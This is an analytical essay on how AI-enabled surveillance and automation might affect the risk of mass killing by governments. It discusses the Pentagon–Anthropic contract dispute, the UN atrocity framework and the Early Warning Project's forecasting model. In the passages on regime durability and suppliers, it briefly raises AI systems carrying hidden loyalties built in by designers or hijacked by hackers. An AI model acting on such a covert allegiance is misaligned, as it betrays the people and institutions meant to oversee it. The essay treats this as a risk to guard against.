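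But rulers have also kept people alive because they needed them. Even Mao's grain quotas were meant to leave peasants fit to work. Workers can strike, and taxpayers can resist a government that ruins them. Forethought compares losing this protection to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to become less accountable because they don't depend on their citizens' taxes. A government that took most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care whether anyone else prospered.

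Indifference alone would probably not lead to mass starvation. If AI made a country very rich, feeding everyone would take only a small share of its income. Kuwait and Qatar depend little on taxing their citizens, yet provide them with generous services. Their rulers may do this to win public support, though, and a ruler with automated police would need less of it. The danger would be greater if he wanted land or electricity that people were using, or hated a particular group. He could then cut off people's food or income, knowing that they would die, and Rummel's neglect clause would cover those deaths.

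Robots could therefore remove both a cause of past democide and a reason for rulers to avoid it. Past regimes all needed human labour, so we can't use them to estimate which effect would be larger.

### How long such a government could last

Caplan thought succession determined how long totalitarian rule lasts. In a post for Econlib (2005), he argued that if totalitarian rulers isolate their future leaders from the outside world, they fall dangerously behind rival free countries, but if they don't, foreign influences weaken those leaders' faith in the system. He therefore feared any technology that would help solve the succession problem, and any movement towards world government, which would remove the rivals.

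AI might ease both sides of the dilemma. A ruler could get new technology from AI without sending young officials abroad to study, and he might not need a human successor.

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He quoted this estimate from his chapter in a post for Econlib (2008). Spread evenly over the next thousand years, it comes to about 0.5 percent a century, close to the 0.3 percent that 80,000 Hours gives for a regime that never ends. Both numbers are informed guesses, as Caplan acknowledged about his own, so their similarity is weak support for either.

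Critics could reply that succession matters less than Caplan thought. North Korea's ruling family has twice passed power from father to son without advanced AI. East Germany's government fell in 1989 mainly because it faced mass protests and the Soviet Union would not rescue it.

A more general objection is that AI could make dictators more ignorant. In a 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI may reinforce an autocrat's mistaken beliefs, because it is trained on data that his own regime has distorted. Bad information leads to disastrous policies, but those policies end a regime only if somebody can take advantage of them. Mao's government, for example, survived the Great Leap famine. The objection gives us reason to doubt that an AI dictatorship would be stable, but that doesn't mean it would kill fewer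 people.

The ruler would also have to trust his own machines. Hackers or the systems' designers could turn them against him, and he would have as much trouble as anyone else detecting a hidden loyalty. I think this is the strongest reason to doubt that automated rule would last forever.

Caplan also warned that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could make totalitarianism more likely. Forethought has a similar worry about a single national AI project and advises governments to avoid one unless they need it to reduce other risks.

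### When the supplier refuses

A ruler who replaces people with AI still needs someone to supply it. In 2026 a dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether a supplier can limit what a government does.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's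 products removed within 180 days. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion.

The department had not asked for permission to break the law. Its defenders could say that an elected government should decide how to use what it buys, within limits set by legislators rather than a company. But the law protects people less when a government can rewrite it, or suspend it in an emergency. A contractual ban on mass surveillance would still apply if such surveillance became legal.

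Both sides have won in court because the department used two separate legal powers and Anthropic challenged each. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company and called the department's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling lets the department stop buying Claude but does not let the government punish Anthropic by ordering other agencies to cut ties with it or by barring military contractors from unrelated business with it, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

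On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the department's other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request still appeared to be pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

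Forethought had hoped that contract terms would be a lasting safeguard, since a government cannot change them on its own. Hegseth could not make Anthropic change its terms, but the department could exclude Claude and look for a company with fewer conditions, much as the Chinese army replaced General Xu. One supplier's refusal may cause delay and publicity, but it prevents a use of AI only if other capable suppliers refuse too. They are less likely to refuse if they could lose business far beyond the disputed contract, so the courts' decisions about such punishment matter more than whether the department uses Claude.

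Unlike a soldier, a company can refuse on behalf of every copy of its AI, and can do so publicly before anyone gives an order. But its executives are unelected, and Forethought considers them the people most likely to build hidden loyalties into the AI. As a remedy, Forethought proposes that armies use AI from several independent companies. That would make it harder for one executive to control an army, but also easier for a government to replace a company that refused.

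## How control capacity could be scored in atrocity forecasting

The two best-known tools for warning of mass killing are a United Nations checklist of warning signs and a yearly ranking of countries by the Early Warning Project, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College. Neither measures how closely a government can watch its people. Either could add a score for surveillance, but that score would mislead unless assessors also judged separately what restrains the government, what threatens it and whether it can cut people off from food and medicine.

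### The UN checklist

The UN's 2014 Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes lists 14 risk factors for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Eight apply to all three crimes, and the other six each apply to only one. Each factor has indicators that analysts look for in reports from a country. The framework does not combine the indicators into a score, so two analysts can weigh the same facts differently.

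Risk Factor 5 in the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes is the capacity to commit atrocities. Its indicators include personnel, weapons, training, money and a culture of obedience. In the Stimson Center's *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2022), Federica D'Alessandra and Ross James Gildea of Oxford University examined whether new technology had made six of the framework's 14 risk factors out of date. They found that Risk Factor 5 does not mention a government's ability to track and target victims, and they suggested changes to several other indicators.

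| What the UN framework lists | What D'Alessandra and Gildea would add |
|---|---|
| A stronger security apparatus | Whether safeguards exist before and after a government installs AI surveillance |
| Official documents that reveal an intent to destroy a group | Posts from unofficial social media accounts, as in Myanmar |
| Security procedures that discriminate against a group | Unintended bias in face recognition, including its use in housing and health care |
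| Resources prepared for attacks on civilians | Investment in AI surveillance, spyware and phone-cracking tools |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Autonomous weapons |

D'Alessandra and Gildea suggest that a rise in spending on surveillance could be a sign of future atrocities. They also say that assessors should look at the safeguards around AI rather than treat its growing lawful use as a threat. The second suggestion fits the evidence better, since Britain and Sudan both use such tools. But they did not review the framework's factors on weak state institutions and missing safeguards, which cover courts, a free press and other constraints. Their review therefore gives more guidance on what a government could do than on what might stop it.

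The UN is unlikely to rewrite the framework soon. Chaloka Beyani, its special adviser on preventing genocide, said in the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's podcast interview *EVAP Ep 55 Special Adviser Beyani* (2026) that the Security Council had adopted the framework and that his office might not seek a revision in the present political climate. Instead, the office asked a group of experts in late 2025 how to apply the existing text to newer problems. It is also writing guidance notes, including one on gender-related hate speech that takes account of AI. A similar note on tracking and targeting could fill the gap in Risk Factor 5. The United Nations' *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026), a report by the secretary-general, still recommends the 2014 indicators.

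### The Early Warning Project

The Early Warning Project looks for countries that resemble those where past mass killings began. It defines a mass killing as deliberate actions by an armed group that kill at least 1,000 noncombatants in its own country within a year. The killers must also have targeted the victims as members of a group, such as an ethnic, political or economic group or the residents of an area.

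The project's definition of a deliberate death is close to Rummel's practical intent. It includes deaths from forced starvation, labour and relocation if the perpetrators could reasonably have expected them, whereas Rummel required officials to know that people were dying. The project's test is therefore easier to meet when a ruler has silenced everyone who might have told him about the deaths. The project excludes deaths from unanticipated effects of government policy.

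The model uses about 30 variables, such as population, infant mortality, recent coups, battle deaths, bans on political parties and earlier mass killings. A logistic regression turns them into a probability, *p*, that a new mass killing will begin within two years:

**log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …**

Each *x* is a variable and each *b* is its weight in the model. With so many variables and so few mass killings, some weights would reflect coincidences in the historical data. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) warn that a model that fits the past very closely may forecast badly. The project therefore uses an elastic net, a method that penalizes large weights. The penalty shrinks all the weights and reduces some to zero, which removes those variables from the model.

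The Early Warning Project tested its model by fitting it to one period and checking its forecasts for later years, which Rummel never did. According to the project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), about two in three of the countries that went on to have a new mass killing were in its top 30. Thirty countries chosen at random from the 168 would have included about 18 percent of them, so the model is much better than chance. But new mass killings begin in only about two countries a year, so in a typical year the top 30 includes one or two of those countries and at least 28 where no new mass killing begins.

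The latest edition of the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, published in December 2025, covers 2025 and 2026 and ranks Myanmar first, followed by Chad, Sudan and India. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports that India's estimated risk was 7.5 percent, the highest for any country without a mass killing already under way. The Early Warning Project ranked Iran fifteenth a few weeks before Iranian security forces shot thousands of protesters. That looks like a success for the model, although a list of 30 countries will sometimes include the right one by luck.

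None of the Early Warning Project's variables measures surveillance. The closest are censorship, freedom of discussion and repression of civil society. A government that tracked every phone would score worse on these only if people became afraid to speak or organize. The project also requires data going back to at least 1960, which rules out almost any measure of digital technology.

Adding a surveillance variable would not show whether surveillance causes killing, because the model's variables are chosen only for how well they predict it. For example, countries that have not accepted a particular human rights protocol have a higher estimated risk, but the project does not claim that signing it would save lives. Small changes to the model can also move rankings a lot. South Sudan rose from 86th to 18th in one year mainly for this reason, so a country's rise after someone added surveillance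 data might reflect little change in its actual risk.

The Early Warning Project leaves out two situations that matter for AI-enabled control. It does not forecast killing across borders, so it excludes the war in Gaza. It also forecasts only new episodes, and an episode continues until fewer than 100 members of the targeted group have died in each of three consecutive years. The project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024) treats North Korea's killing of suspected opponents as one episode that began in 1948. If an AI-enabled dictatorship killed thousands of people in its first year and 150 a year for the next century, the project would count only one onset.

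### Existing measures of digital control

The most useful data on digital control come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that asks experts to score each country's politics. Its digital indicators start in 2000 and cover censorship, internet shutdowns and government monitoring of political content on social media. For filtering and shutdowns, the experts score what a government can do separately from what it does, a distinction Rummel's index didn't make. But the monitoring question covers only social media, not cameras, payments or travel. The experts also scored the years before 2019 in hindsight, so knowledge of later repression may have influenced their scores.

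Inventories of purchases cover more kinds of technology. In 2019, the political scientist Steven Feldstein compiled an index of AI surveillance for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, and found the technology in at least 75 of 176 countries, including 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. A forecaster who relied on the index alone might conclude that democracies were the greater danger. The index is also out of date, and a pilot project in one city could count as much as a national network. The Chinese procurement records that Beraja and his colleagues used are much better because they show when and where police bought equipment, but few governments publish similar records.

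An assessor could avoid some of these problems by treating possession, use, integration and legal limits as separate questions.

| | What to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | What the equipment can do | Iran's licence to search video for up to 100 million faces |
| Use | How often officials use it, and against whom | Iranian police questioning suspected protesters |
| Integration | Whether one official can combine records from many agencies | The police platform in Xinjiang |
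| Legal limits | Who can stop a system, and whether they ever have | The court challenge that ended Australia's Robodebt scheme |

A score for control capacity should measure whether a government has surveillance systems, whether it uses them, how well they are integrated, and how many people are available to act on the results. Xinjiang's platform would have achieved much less without officials to visit people's homes. Legal limits should count toward a separate score for constraint, which Rummel's index did not separate from control.

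### Yearly risk and total risk

Surveillance could make mass killing less likely in any one year but more likely over a government's lifetime. If it helps a government stay in power, even a low yearly risk has more time to lead to a killing. If the yearly chance *p* never changes, the chance of at least one mass killing in *T* years is:

**1 − (1 − p)ᵀ**

The table uses invented numbers to compare two governments.

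| | Yearly chance | Years in power | Chance of at least one mass killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little surveillance | 1% | 20 | About 18% |
| Extensive surveillance | 0.5% | 100 | About 39% |

Here surveillance halves the yearly risk but more than doubles the total risk over the government's time in power. The two governments would carry the same total risk if the second lasted about 40 years, because doubling the time in power roughly cancels out halving a small yearly risk. A two-year forecast would show only that surveillance had cut the risk from about 2 percent to 1 percent, because a forecast of that length cannot capture an effect on how long a regime lasts. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19* does give good reasons for using two years. The longer period leaves time for prevention and improves accuracy, since the exact timing of a killing is hard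 to predict.

The most important assumption in the example is that the yearly risk stays constant. Rummel's data suggest that it doesn't, since totalitarian regimes did most of their killing early on. Suppose the second government's yearly risk was 0.5 percent for 20 years and 0.05 percent for the next 80. Its total risk would be about 13 percent, less than the first government's. A late succession crisis could raise the total again.

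The example also ignores what happens after the first government falls. If its successors had the same 1 percent yearly risk for the remaining 80 years, the chance of a mass killing over the century would be about 63 percent, and the long-lived surveillance state would be safer. It would be more dangerous only if the successors' yearly risk averaged less than about 0.37 percent. A regime's longevity is therefore most worrying where a much safer government would probably replace it.

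Finally, the example assumes that surveillance makes a regime last five times as long, but there is little evidence for any particular figure. The formula also counts only whether a mass killing happens, so it treats 1,000 deaths and a million deaths alike.

### Four separate scores

A better assessment would score the following four conditions for each population a government controls.

| Score | What a high score means | Evidence |
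|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Someone can stop or punish those who order killing | Court rulings that the government obeyed, lost elections, officials who refused orders and kept their jobs |
| Control capacity | Officials can identify, find and reach most people | Possession, use and integration of surveillance, and staff to act on it |
| Motive or threat | Rulers fear losing power or want to be rid of a group | Uprisings, wars, coup attempts, earlier massacres, official speeches |
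| Control of survival goods | People cannot get food, medicine or money without the state's consent | Closed borders, ration systems, blocked payments, bans on private trade |

A different person should assign each of the four scores, so that a coder who has just read about a government's cameras doesn't assume that its courts are weak. The coders should record their scores before anyone knows whether a mass killing has followed, and should enter "unknown" rather than guess where evidence is missing.

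Motive deserves its own score because it improved forecasts when Hazlett (2011) tested Harff's 2003 model. Her model did not produce usable forecasts on newer data without adjustment. After he adjusted it, two of its warning signs, earlier genocide and rulers from an ethnic minority, no longer predicted anything. A model focused on the strategic motives of threatened regimes did better, including on data he had not used to build it. His result fits the contrast between Xinjiang and Iran.

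Most forecasts don't measure control of survival goods, except through rough proxies such as infant mortality. The World Peace Foundation's *A Humanitarian Lexicon for Darker Times* describes the legal scholar David Marcus's scale, which sorts acts that cause famine into four degrees. The first includes using starvation to exterminate people or force them to submit. The second, in which a government recklessly continues a policy after learning that it is causing mass starvation, is closest to Rummel's neglect clause. Assessors could use the scale to grade how a government behaved in earlier food crises, then ask whether it now has more power to cut off supplies.

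Adding the four scores would hide the most important question, which is whether surveillance has a different effect when nothing restrains the government. Suppose one mass killing begins per 1,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year) among strongly constrained governments, with or without extensive surveillance, and eight begin per 1,000 among weakly constrained governments with little surveillance. These invented rates help show what each theory would predict for weakly constrained governments with extensive surveillance.

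| Effect of surveillance under weak constraint | New mass killings per 1,000 country-years | Expected among 40 countries in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| It makes killing easier | 16 | 6.4 |
| It makes no difference | 8 | 3.2 |
| It replaces killing, as the substitution argument holds | 4 | 1.6 |

Control capacity may matter more when rulers are less constrained. A researcher would test this in a regression by adding a variable that multiplies control capacity by lack of constraint. The same method could show whether capacity matters more when rulers feel threatened. Control of survival goods needs a separate test with deaths from deprivation as the outcome.

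### Data that could test the scores

Even ten years of good data might not show which of the three theories is right. If three mass killings began among the 40 countries in the example, every theory would remain plausible. The chance of exactly three is about 7 percent if surveillance makes killing easier, 22 percent if it makes no difference and 14 percent if it replaces killing. The Early Warning Project's *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* explains that the project does not forecast genocide partly because statistical models struggle to find patterns in a very small number of events. Mass killings by governments with AI-enabled control are even rarer than genocides.

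Researchers could learn more quickly from events that are more common than mass killing, such as police shootings of protesters, deaths in custody, mass detentions and the withdrawal of rations. To make comparisons like those in Xu's study of China's Golden Shield, they would need to know when each system began working in each province or city. But a score that predicts detention may not predict killing. In Xinjiang, a high score would have been followed by mass detention but not by mass killing.

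Most political data are also too slow to show a crisis developing. The Early Warning Project's current ranking uses information from 2024, so it could not reflect the currency collapse that set off Iran's protests in December 2025. *Forecasting Scary Events* uses monthly data on civic activity from Machine Learning for Peace, which could help track how threatened a government feels. It also tries to predict changes in US travel advisories, which are much more common than mass killings. Advisories are a poor substitute for a death toll, however, because they also respond to epidemics and natural disasters.

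The four scores would be useful if they improved forecasts for years that researchers had not used to build the model. The Early Warning Project publishes its data and code, so someone could add the scores and check whether more than two in three new mass killings then occurred in the 30 highest-ranked countries. With about two new cases a year, that comparison would take a long time. It would also make surveillance look less dangerous than it is if heavily monitored states hid their killings.

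### Using the same technology for prevention

D'Alessandra and Gildea write that investigators already use satellite images to follow perpetrators in countries such as South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Myanmar. Software can also map arms imports, detect fake videos and track dehumanizing language, which may precede an attack. Global Issues' *Global atrocity risks rising, warns new UN adviser on genocide prevention* (2025) reports that Beyani's office works with Meta and Google on online incitement.

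Monitoring may be particularly useful against famine. The World Peace Foundation's *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025) points out that starvation takes months, so outsiders have time to act on what they learn. However, humanitarian agencies often lack access to data and struggle to connect food statistics with the plans of armies and governments; satellites, for example, cannot show whether an official intends to let a convoy through.

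The same tools can put people in danger. A system that detects hate speech can also be used to find dissent, and a map of threatened villages would help anyone planning to attack them. A false warning can increase tension between groups. Prevention rarely requires a list of names, so organizations could reduce the danger by monitoring places and troop movements instead of individuals, and by storing sensitive records outside the country.

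Better detection will not help if nobody responds. In May 2024 the Holocaust Museum warned of an imminent risk of genocide in North Darfur, where the Rapid Support Forces, the militia at war with Sudan's army, were closing in on El Fasher. In August 2025 researchers at Yale University used satellite images to show that the militia was building earth walls around the city to trap its residents. The militia captured El Fasher that October and massacred civilians. No outside force had come to protect them in the 17 months since the museum's warning.
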